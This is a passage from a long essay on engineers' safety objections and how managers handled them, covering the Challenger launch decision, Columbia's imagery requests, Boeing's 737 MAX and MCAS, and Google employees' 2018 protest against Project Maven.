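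Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, asked Kilminster for his view, and Kilminster said he could not recommend launching either. Mulloy then argued that the data did not change NASA's existing reasons for accepting the joint. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. The Rogers Commission also asked Mulloy about a remark that Thiokol apparently wanted him to wait until April. He thought he had said something like it, though probably not on the call. He said he meant that Thiokol was inventing a new rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights.

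Thiokol had made its request harder to grant than it needed to be. Waiting for a warmer afternoon would have delayed the launch by hours, and NASA had just put off a launch because of wind. But a minimum of 53°F could have held up launches all winter. Though McDonald himself could see why NASA questioned 53°F, he could not understand how it could accept a launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which he understood the motor to be qualified.

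At about 10.30 Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but Thiokol's people in Utah talked among themselves for half an hour. In Boisjoly's account, in the Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, the discussion began with Jerry Mason, the senior manager there, saying softly that they had to make a management decision. Thompson went up to the managers and sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly put the photographs of the soot in front of them. Both stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth executive, Calvin Wiggins, made the decision, and the engineers had no vote.

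Lund and Mason remembered a calm discussion of the facts. The managers relied on tests in which a ring still sealed after engineers had cut 0.125 inches out of it, about three times the worst erosion so far by the managers' estimate. They also relied on the second ring, although NASA had classified it in its list of critical parts since 1982 as a backup that might not work.

Meanwhile, McDonald was arguing with Mulloy at Kennedy. Mulloy said the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called that asinine, because so much propellant would cool by only a few degrees even after hours at 100 below zero. He said he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch outside the motor's limits. His appeal to those limits was perhaps the strongest argument anyone made that night, since it needed no new data. But the line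 was muted, so the managers in Utah did not hear it. Just before the break, they had heard McDonald suggest that they consider Hardy's point that the second ring would be in position to seal. NASA's side took that as support for launching.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the reasons for launching and recommended that NASA go ahead. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly was so upset that he did not remember the question. He also told the Commission that managers were entitled to weigh an engineer's advice and decide against it, so he had seen no point in doing more.

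NASA wanted the recommendation in writing. McDonald said he refused to sign it, so the signature had to come from Utah. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request to McDonald, which would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all such papers. Kilminster, McDonald's direct superior, signed the page and faxed it at 11.45, and McDonald collected it from the machine. McDonald's refusal caused no delay, because another Thiokol manager could sign. Kilminster's refusal earlier in the evening had been enough to hold the launch.

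McDonald kept arguing for a delay, now also citing the ice on the launch pad and the rough seas facing the booster recovery ships. The NASA managers told him that the decision was not his concern and that they would pass his points on as advice. Mulloy and Reinartz then telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. They warned him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes at sea, but did not mention the O-rings, a matter Mulloy considered settled at his own level. Four senior officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. Thomas said that he would not have launched if he had known.

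Early the next morning an inspection team measured surface temperatures of about 25°F on the left booster and 8°F near the bottom of the right one. NASA had no limit for surface temperature, so the team did not report the readings. The shuttle lifted off at 11.38, with the joints at an estimated 31°F. Smoke came from the lowest field joint of the right booster in the first second.

### The burden of proof

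Before a shuttle flight, the contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready. Lund testified that on 27 January the roles "kind of switched", and that Thiokol's managers had looked for a way to prove that the motor would not work. They could not find one, so they approved the launch. A colleague of Boisjoly's said the engineers at the meeting had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe.

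Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that nobody could have proved the seals would fail. If he had proved that all of them would, he would have been wrong, because five of them held. Even a perfect analysis would have produced only a probability. If a joint has a 1 in 8 chance of destroying the shuttle, a contractor cannot come close to proving that the flight is safe, but an engineer cannot prove that it will fail either, because seven times out of eight it won't. The launch decision then depends almost entirely on which of the two must be proved.

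Nobody announced that the rule had changed. Hardy denied that the discussion was unusual, and Reinartz denied urging Thiokol to change its mind. Lund said he noticed the reversal only several days later. If he had noticed it that evening, he could have left the recommendation unchanged on the grounds that no shuttle booster had ever fired, in flight or on a test stand, with its joints below 40°F, and the forecast for launch was 26°F.

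### What the flight data could show

By January 1986 NASA had boosters from 23 flights to examine, as those from another flight had sunk. According to the Rogers Commission, four of the 23 flights had joint temperatures below 65°F, and all four had damage or signs of heat in a field joint. Only 3 of the 19 warmer flights did. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven affected flights would include all four of the coldest would have been 1 in 253. This somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because 65°F stands out as a dividing line only when the results are known.

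The Rogers Commission printed two plots of O-ring damage against launch temperature, one with only the damaged flights and one with all flights. The damaged flights alone are scattered between 53°F and 75°F with no clear trend. Adding the 16 undamaged flights, all at 66°F or above, shows that damage was clearly more common at lower temperatures. On the night of the teleconference, the argument centered on two damaged flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F.

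The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989) estimated the risk in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*. They used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no outcomes so that the estimated probability always stays between 0 and 1. With t as the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, their estimate of the chance that any one of the six first rings in the field joints would show damage was:

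p = 1 / (1 + e^−(5.085 − 0.1156t))

The negative coefficient on t means damage becomes more likely as the joint gets colder. Each degree of cooling raises the odds of damage by about 12 per cent, and a ten-degree drop roughly triples them.

| Joint temperature | 5.085 − 0.1156t | Chance of damage to each ring | Expected number of damaged rings out of six | Chance of catastrophic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
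| 31°F | 1.50 | 82% | 4.9 | 13% |
| 60°F | −1.85 | 14% | 0.8 | 2% |

Damage to a first ring had never destroyed a shuttle, so the last column needed more steps. Dalal and his colleagues multiplied the chance of that damage by estimates of the chance that gas would get past the first ring, damage the second and then get past it too. At 31°F, this gave each joint about a 2.3 per cent chance of failure. The chance that at least one of six joints would fail was therefore 1 − (1 − 0.023)^6, or 13 per cent, which they treated as a minimum.

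The estimates at 31°F are rough because that temperature was 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data. The 90 per cent interval for the number of damaged rings ran from about one to all six. The statistician Michael Lavine objected in 1991 that an estimate so far outside the data depends heavily on the curve one assumes. The leak test also complicates the link between cold and damage. It blew holes in the putty that let gas through to the rings, and NASA had raised the test pressure for the field joints to 200 pounds per square inch in 1984, before all four cold flights. But among the 15 flights tested at that pressure, all 4 cold ones had damage or heating and only 2 of the 11 warmer ones did, so the pressure cannot explain the whole pattern.

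Delaying the launch until the temperature reached 60°F would have cut the estimated risk by a factor of about six. An estimated risk of 13 per cent would have been far too high for a launch under the usual rule, but under the rule Thiokol's managers adopted that evening, it would have meant that the engineers had failed to prove their case.

### Tufte and the engineers' charts

Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his books on displaying data, put much of the blame on the charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argued that the Thiokol engineers had reached the right conclusion but presented it badly. None of their charts showed both temperature and damage for every flight. Tufte drew the plot he thought they should have shown, with the flights ordered by temperature, a damage score for each, and the forecast temperature for Challenger's launch far to the left. He believed few people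 could have seen it and still approved the launch.

Boisjoly answered Tufte in a 2002 paper, *Representation and Misrepresentation*, written with David Hoeker, Stefan Young and the philosopher Wade Robison. They argued that Tufte's plot tracked the wrong effect, because his score mixed different kinds of damage while the engineers were worried about gas getting past the rings. They also objected that the plot mixed O-ring temperatures with air temperatures, and that the engineers did not have the O-ring temperatures for all the flights that evening. Boisjoly's earlier account gives this last point some support, since Thiokol had worked out even the crucial figure of 53°F only after finding the damage. They also argued that Tufte was judging the engineers by the standard NASA had wrongly imposed on them, which was to prove that the launch was unsafe.

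Tufte was right that the undamaged flights were important evidence. Even a rough list using air temperatures might have answered the objection the NASA managers relied on, about the flight at 75°F. But his argument does not fit the order of events very well. The charts had persuaded Lund, who wrote the recommendation not to launch, and Kilminster, who endorsed it. Both changed their minds after Marshall objected, without seeing any new flight data. A better chart might have made it harder for them to give way, or given Hardy less reason to be appalled, but nobody can know whether it would have outweighed the wishes of Thiokol's main customer.

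### The Commission and Diane Vaughan

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". It criticized Marshall for trying to settle serious problems internally instead of reporting them to higher management. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Commission argued that the managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. On this view, better communication and a stronger safety system would probably have stopped the launch.

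The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records and at first expected to find misconduct. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules, and that this made the case alarming. She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of a known fault because it has not yet caused a disaster. When a flight came back with unexpected damage, engineers would study it, find a reason to think it tolerable and formally accept the risk, and the next flight would go ahead. That decision then became the starting point for judging the next piece of damage.

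The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all. After finding erosion of 0.053 inches in 1981, Thiokol calculated that it could reach at most 0.090 inches and showed in the laboratory that a ring would seal with 0.095 inches missing, so erosion seemed predictable and within a safety margin. When a nozzle joint O-ring came back with 0.171 inches eroded, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row, reasoning that the leak test had missed a faulty ring. Aldrich testified that the booster project had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that tracked anomalies from flight to flight.

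Engineers took part in this as well as managers. In 1984, after Marshall's staff had said that design changes were necessary, Thiokol's engineers decided they could not agree that a change was mandatory. Boisjoly took his main chart for the teleconference unaltered from the August 1985 briefing to headquarters. By his own account, it set out the reasons for continuing to fly, which he had accepted at normal temperatures. Anyone who objects late in a process like this has to explain why a risk they accepted several times has become unacceptable.

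Vaughan's account explains the years before 1986 better than the Commission's does. It is hard to believe that Mulloy knowingly risked seven lives to save a day or so on the schedule. He could also cite a rule for not telling Aldrich, since Thiokol had withdrawn its objection and no launch criterion covered the temperature of the joint. But normalization explains Thiokol's half-hour caucus in Utah less well, because the engineers there no longer treated the fault as normal and the managers knew it. The company also had commercial reasons to give way. McDonald told the Rogers Commission that he had been at Marshall in the week before the launch, negotiating a further contract. The instructions to soften briefings and keep results private suggest that some managers understood how the evidence would look to outsiders.

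### What happened to the engineers, and what NASA changed

In February 1986, at a closed hearing, McDonald stood up in the audience and told the Commission that Thiokol had recommended against launching. Boisjoly gave the Commission his memos and read the one from July aloud at a public hearing. Thiokol took McDonald off his job and cut Boisjoly out of much of the work on the new joint. After Rogers criticized the company in public and members of Congress threatened its contracts, Thiokol reinstated McDonald and put him in charge of the redesign. He stayed with the company until he retired in 2001.

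Boisjoly fared worse than McDonald. Colleagues shunned him, he went on sick leave with what doctors diagnosed as post-traumatic stress, and he never returned to the company. He sued Thiokol without success, and made his living partly by lecturing on engineering ethics until his death in 2012. Both men had disclosed the same facts, and legal protection did little for either. McDonald fared better because politicians with power over Thiokol's income took up his case and the company needed someone to repair the joint.

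NASA did not fly the shuttle again until September 1988. The new joint had a third O-ring, a metal lip that limited how far the gap could open, and heaters to keep the rings warm. No booster joint failed in the remaining 110 flights. NASA also set up a safety office that reported directly to the head of the agency and a confidential system for staff to report hazards.

### The Columbia requests, 2003

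The organizational changes made after Challenger did not last as well as the redesigned joint. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam was not supposed to come off, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August that it had done so on more than 80 per cent of the flights for which pictures existed. Three months before Columbia's launch, a large piece had struck a booster on another flight, and managers had decided not to class it as an in-flight anomaly.

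Engineers could not tell from the launch film how badly the foam had damaged the wing. The Board found that there were three requests during the flight for better pictures, which military satellites or telescopes might have provided. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked who had a formal requirement for them. She found nobody who did, and cancelled the request that other officials had already made to the Defense Department. The engineers could not get the pictures without first showing that the damage was dangerous, which they needed the pictures to do. They instead used a computer model that NASA had tested only on debris hundreds of times smaller, and reported no threat to the flight.

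Rodney Rocha, an engineer who had made one of the requests, drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". In it he mentioned the posters around NASA that told staff to speak up if something was not safe. He showed the draft to a colleague but did not send it. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven of its crew.

Thiokol's engineers had recommended against a launch, while Columbia's engineers asked only for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, and many of them were unsure that anything was wrong. Pictures might not have saved the crew. The Board judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been challenging but feasible if managers had recognized the damage within the first days of the flight. But in both cases engineers had to prove that there was a danger before managers would act, a reversal of the usual burden of proof that Lund had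 described under oath seventeen years before Columbia. The Board recommended that NASA make pictures of every shuttle in orbit a standard requirement, so that engineers would not have to justify asking for them.

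## Boeing employees and the 737 MAX

Some Boeing engineers noticed the weakness that later brought down two 737 MAX airliners, but they raised it mostly as a question in an email, and colleagues reassured them. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, had formally recommended that their customer not launch. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard the two planes.

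The fullest account of what Boeing's staff knew is the US House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using information from whistleblowers and an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The Boeing emails quoted in the report are firmer evidence than its judgements about motive.

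### How MCAS worked

The MAX was an updated version of the 737, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had first certified in 1967. Boeing launched it to compete with Airbus's A320neo. Its larger engines, mounted in a new position, made it less stable in some conditions close to a stall, when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilots.

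MCAS detected the danger from the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. The MAX had a sensor for this on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could push the nose down again after the pilots had raised it.

Pilots could stop MCAS by flipping two switches that cut the electric power to the stabilizer. On the Lion Air plane's second-to-last flight, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to do this, and they landed safely. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea.

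The first design of MCAS worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. According to the House Transportation Committee, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a part failed. The company already had a more cautious version on an air force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, did not activate repeatedly, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

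### The aim of avoiding simulator training

Airlines wanted pilots who flew the previous 737 to move to the MAX without flight simulator training, and Boeing promised them this. Under a December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing had to cut the price of each plane by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the penalty could have reached nearly $400 million. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told congressional staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

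Any new system that pilots might have to practise using was a commercial risk for Boeing. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. The minutes recorded a concern that calling it a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved a stronger version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made stronger. The House Transportation Committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

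That August the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training, which it estimated would take about two hours. Most MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

### The questions engineers asked about MCAS

In November 2012 two Boeing test pilots tried to deal with an unwanted activation of MCAS in a simulator. One, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds, the time FAA guidance assumes. The other took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked colleagues whether Boeing should rate the failure as hazardous, or as catastrophic because some pilots would not recognize it quickly enough.

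The rating mattered because, under FAA guidance, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. Boeing could hardly have justified relying on one sensor if it had rated an unwanted activation as catastrophic, but its assessment did not rate it severely enough to require a second sensor. The ten-second result appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018. Boeing found no record of having shown these documents to the FAA and said it was not required to.

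On 17 December 2015 an engineer asked by email whether Boeing was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures with the MCAS implementation" or whether something checked the reading. The email was sent 15 months before the FAA certified the MAX and nearly three years before the first crash. Boeing delivered the plane with this weakness still present: MCAS read only one sensor.

The same engineer raised concerns again in June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS kept undoing the pilot's adjustments, and recommended that Boeing investigate. In the emails that followed, someone asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and another engineer replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either crash. A second engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot who kept fighting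 MCAS could eventually end up "in a large mistrim", with the stabilizer far out of position, which is roughly what happened to both crews.

A review meeting on 22 June settled the matter. According to its minutes, there was "no need to redesign" because other systems would react to a faulty reading, and the small changes agreed at the meeting needed no extra flight tests. Boeing later told Congress that its experts and pilots had judged that crews could manage the problem with familiar techniques.

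Of all the concerns Boeing's staff raised, these came closest to the established cause of the crashes. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor set off MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control. The answers the engineers got were based on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognize what was happening. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would respond to all the alarms a failed sensor would set off at once. Normalization of deviance explains little here, because the stronger MCAS had no record of near-misses for engineers to get used to.

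These engineers stopped raising their questions after colleagues answered them, so no manager had to overrule them. Teal told congressional staff that when he approved the stronger MCAS, he did not know that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react. He said he had relied on his engineers, none of whom formally reported to him. Several people at Boeing each knew part of the problem, but a decisive objection would have had to present all three facts to someone who could order a change.

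These emails stand out more in hindsight than they did at the time. But the fix would not have required new technology, since Boeing had already put a safer version of the system on the tanker.

### Curtis Ewbank and synthetic airspeed

Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who worked on the MAX's cockpit systems, wanted Boeing to add a feature called synthetic airspeed, which calculates a plane's speed from several sources of data so that a computer can check the ordinary speed measurements. The Boeing 787 already had a version. According to The Daily Herald, a newspaper in Washington state, Ewbank wrote in his 2019 complaint that managers had twice rejected the idea because of "cost and potential (pilot) training impact", and that Teal had rejected it a third time for the same reasons. The House Transportation Committee also found that an engineer had proposed the system in 2013 and that managers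 had rejected it because of its cost and the risk that pilots would need simulator training.

Ewbank resigned in 2015 after Boeing dismissed his concerns, and returned in 2018, according to AirInsight's *MAX Whistleblower Identifies Additional Issues with MAX* (2020). He filed his internal ethics complaint only after the second crash. He had waited because he feared retaliation, according to Fox Business's *Boeing cut 737 Max safety system to save money*. CNN's *Boeing engineer filed complaint alleging culture of profit over safety* (2019) reported that Boeing sent the complaint to the Justice Department.

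Synthetic airspeed was not directly related to MCAS, but Ewbank argued that it could detect a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, according to BusinessDay. Detecting a fault would not by itself have stopped MCAS. Boeing would also have had to program MCAS to switch off when the computer found a bad reading, or the pilots would have had to understand the warning and act on it in time. In his complaint, Ewbank was not sure that synthetic airspeed would have prevented the crashes, according to Plant's *Reports say Boeing insider filed safety complaint about Max*. By 2020 he believed that it might have, according to The Daily Herald's *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 Max*.

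Ewbank made his request years before the crashes but linked the two only afterwards. His case is weak evidence that Boeing ignored a warning about MCAS, but much better evidence that managers were rejecting safety features for fear that they would require simulator training for pilots. That fear also made a frank discussion of MCAS less likely.

### Why the FAA's representatives at Boeing did not stop the design

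The engineer who asked about the single sensor in 2015 was also one of Boeing's "authorized representatives". The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of an airliner, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve designs on its behalf. In this role they are supposed to represent the regulator, not the company. Since 2009 Boeing had chosen and managed these employees itself. Under the older system, the FAA appointed them and dealt with them directly.

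The FAA's delegation of certification work to Boeing gave some of the company's engineers formal sign-off authority, which Thiokol's engineers had lacked. But a representative's approval covered only whether a particular system met particular rules, not whether the whole plane was safe or whether pilots would understand it. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed how Boeing had certified MCAS. Its draft report found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no breach of the rules. A representative who had refused to approve MCAS in 2016 would therefore have had difficulty citing a rule it broke.

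The representatives could still have told the FAA what they knew. The House Transportation Committee documented four instances on the MAX in which they failed to act in the FAA's interest, though not all four instances broke its rules. One representative agreed to the plan to play down MCAS as a new function. At least four knew about the ten-second simulator test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them reported it to the FAA. The engineer who raised the concerns in 2015 and 2016 did not tell the FAA about the 2016 ones either.

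The fourth instance involved an alert meant to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing found that the alert did not work on most MAX planes, and a representative agreed to put off the repair until 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 planes without a working alert and had not told the airlines or the FAA.

Boeing's November 2016 survey of its representatives suggests one reason for their silence. Of those who answered, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey covered the representatives' work in general, so it does not show that pressure silenced anyone over MCAS. In the emails of June 2016, test pilots and other engineers, whose opinions a reasonable person would respect, told the representative that the problem was minor, which looks more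 like persuasion than pressure. An independent FAA inspector would have heard the same arguments, but would not have had to work with the people making them.

It is unclear whether a call to the FAA would have changed the design. The House Transportation Committee thought that if the FAA had fully understood MCAS, it would probably have classed the system as critical to safety and examined it much more closely. But the committee's investigators also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, for instance over lightning protection on the 787. In a later survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 49 per cent of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed. An FAA engineer who took up the question might have run into the same difficulties as Boeing's employees.

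### Ed Pierson and the Renton factory

Ed Pierson, a retired navy officer and senior manager at Boeing's 737 MAX factory in Renton, Washington, objected to how the company was building the plane. In 2018 Boeing was trying to raise production from 47 planes a month to 52. *Former Boeing manager warned company about 737 Max production* (Aratani and Duncan, 2019) reported his account of a "factory in chaos", where employees worked seven days a week and overtime had more than doubled. Parts arrived late, so workers did jobs out of sequence. Pierson knew that badly installed or badly tested wiring could cause intermittent errors in critical systems.

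On 9 June 2018 Pierson bypassed several levels of management and emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme. He wrote that "all my internal warning bells are going off" and that for the first time he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. He recommended stopping the line until workers could catch up. It took him five weeks to get a meeting. When Pierson said that the armed forces would halt operations over smaller problems, Campbell replied, by Pierson's account, that the military was not a profit-making organization. Campbell's email of 20 July, which Pierson (2019) later gave to Congress, began "Great insight". Boeing kept increasing production, and Pierson retired that August.

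After the Lion Air crash he wrote to Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and its board. After the Ethiopian crash he went to the NTSB, the FAA and the Transportation Department, but got either no response or what he called "lackluster" ones, according to AVweb's *Whistleblower testifies on unsafe conditions at Boeing 737 factory*. In June 2019 his lawyer, Havian (2019), urged the NTSB to find out whether mistakes at Renton had caused the sensors to fail. Boeing called the suggested link between the factory and the crashes "completely unfounded", according to KIRO 7, a Seattle television station.

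The evidence on the Lion Air plane mostly counts against Pierson's theory. The sensor that gave MCAS false readings on the plane's last flight was a replacement that a Florida repair firm had rebuilt in 2017 and a mechanic in Bali had installed the day before the crash, so it did not come from Renton. The Ethiopian case is less clear. Ethiopia's investigators blamed electrical faults that dated from the plane's manufacture, but the NTSB disagreed and thought something, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor.

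Even if Ethiopia's investigators were right, Pierson objected to factory conditions that could produce defective parts, while the established cause of the crashes was a design that let one bad part bring down a plane. A pause at Renton in the summer of 2018 might have prevented some manufacturing defects, but it would not have changed MCAS or stopped birds, airport equipment and poor repairs from damaging sensors. Later events suggest Pierson was right to worry about the factory, but his June 2018 warning did not point to the danger that killed 346 people.

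### The grounding

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA issued advice to pilots that did not mention MCAS by name. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November 2018, after they had asked. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. Although its officials knew about MCAS and had this estimate, the FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

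Within three days of the second crash, China, the European Union, Canada and others barred the MAX from flying. The FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019, when airlines had 387 of the planes. The regulators did not need Boeing's agreement, and the company could not avoid their orders by finding someone more willing to sign off.

Boeing then made most of the changes that its employees' questions had pointed towards. The new MCAS read both sensors and did not activate repeatedly, and the company repaired the alert. In January 2020 it recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, which it had spent years trying to avoid. That month, 18 months after Pierson had asked for a pause, it also stopped the Renton line because it could not deliver the planes it was building. It restarted the line in May. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020.

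Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the crisis would cost it about $19 billion. If simulator training had cost Boeing only the $400 million discount to Southwest, paying it would have made financial sense as long as the training cut the chance of such a disaster by at least about 2 percentage points. The true cost was higher, because Boeing had made the same promise to other airlines. Still, the comparison suggests that the engineers and the shareholders wanted the same outcome, and that the main failure was in how Boeing judged the risk. Threats to resign would have been a poor way to correct that judgment, but a simulator test with all the alarms sounding might have worked.

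### The 2020 law and the door plug

Boeing employees had more influence on the law passed after the crashes than on the plane. Whistleblowers gave congressional investigators records such as the 2016 survey, and in December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move a plane's controls without a command from the pilots. The law gives the FAA a say in which company employees act on its behalf, protects those employees' right to speak to the agency directly, and forbids managers to interfere with their work. It also extends the aviation whistleblower statute to manufacturers' employees.

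The law improved the representatives' position but did not make them independent. In February 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganized the representatives' management to make retaliation against them harder, but that retaliation was still possible under the new structure.

On 5 January 2024, as the panel was finishing its work, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The plug fills an unused emergency exit. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's Renton factory had removed the plug to repair rivets and put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place, and Boeing had no record of the removal. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed the company for not giving its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and also faulted the FAA's supervision.

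This was the kind of error Pierson had feared in 2018. In April 2024 he told a Senate subcommittee that the same manufacturing conditions had led to both crashes and to the Alaska Airlines accident (Pierson, 2024). The NTSB's findings support him on the Alaska Airlines accident but not on the crashes. He had also left Renton more than five years before that accident, so evidence from people still working there is more useful. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) published allegations from one of them, Sam Mohawk, a quality investigator who said the factory systematically disregarded the records it was supposed to keep of faulty parts.

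### The criminal case and production limits

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that employees had deceived the FAA group that set pilot training for the MAX. The case was not about the decision to use one sensor. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and improved its compliance programme. Forkner was the only person they put on trial, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

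The door plug blew out two days before the agreement's three-year term ended. In May 2024 prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement, and in July the company agreed to plead guilty. A federal judge rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025 the Justice Department made a new agreement that let Boeing avoid a conviction by committing about $1.1 billion to fines, compensation and safety improvements. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025, although he doubted that the agreement served the public interest. Relatives of the victims appealed.

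The FAA has constrained Boeing more directly by limiting production. After the door-plug accident, it limited Boeing to 38 MAX planes a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, shortly after letting Boeing resume some of the final safety checks on new planes that the FAA had taken over in 2019. Boeing needs the FAA's agreement for each increase. It planned to reach 47 a month during 2026, the rate it was trying to increase when Pierson wrote to Campbell.

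## Google staff and military AI, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Google employees got the company to give up a project that its managers hoped to expand, something nobody at Thiokol or Boeing had managed. In 2026 hundreds of employees asked Google to turn down a much broader contract with the Pentagon, but it signed anyway.

Unlike the engineers at Thiokol and Boeing, who worried that a product would fail, most of the Google protesters worried about what the product would do if it worked. Few of them were building it. No test could have settled their dispute with managers, who could disagree without being wrong about any fact.

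### What Project Maven was

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in April 2017 because it was collecting far more drone video than its analysts could watch. The department said the project's first task was to build computer-vision software for analysts "encumbered by the sheer volume" of footage from counterterrorism and counterinsurgency operations (Gray 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*).

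The software did object detection. Engineers train a neural network on many images in which people have marked and named objects such as vehicles and buildings. The network then finds and labels similar objects in new footage, so an analyst doesn't have to watch hours of empty road to find a truck. The Pentagon wanted Maven to recognize 38 classes of objects, and The Intercept (2019) was still asking what they were a year after the project became public.

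Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 and supplied machine-learning software, some of it open source, along with engineers to adapt it. According to an internal timeline quoted in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), a Google team visited Beale Air Force Base that October to meet the analysts who would test the software from the following June. The engineers were to start with detecting and classifying objects, with limited tracking, but they were already considering what the timeline called "more challenging use-cases".

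Google said the software flagged images for a person to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". The first claim fairly described object detection, but the second was harder to defend, because an analyst who finds a truck may pass its position to someone who attacks it.

Google never announced the contract, and very few people knew about it. Google was a subcontractor to ECS Federal, and neither company could issue a press release without the other's consent. Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, warned colleagues that the news would get out eventually and suggested releasing it on Google's own terms. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, feared that the press would portray Google as secretly building AI weapons.

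### The 2018 protest

Employees outside the project learned about it in late February 2018, when someone described it on an internal mailing list. The news site Gizmodo reported it in March. Around this time nine engineers in the cloud division refused to build an "air gap" feature, which would have kept customers' data on machines with no connection to outside networks and helped Google qualify for classified work. Managers postponed the feature.

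Staff then wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". More than 3,000 people had signed the letter by April and more than 4,000 by June, or nearly 5 per cent of the workforce of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Researchers outside Google published their own open letter, and a wider petition asked Amazon, Microsoft and IBM to stay out of war as well.

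In May about a dozen employees resigned. Some objected to the work itself and others to how little the company had told them. One told Gizmodo that they had become "less and less impressed" with how managers were treating people's concerns.

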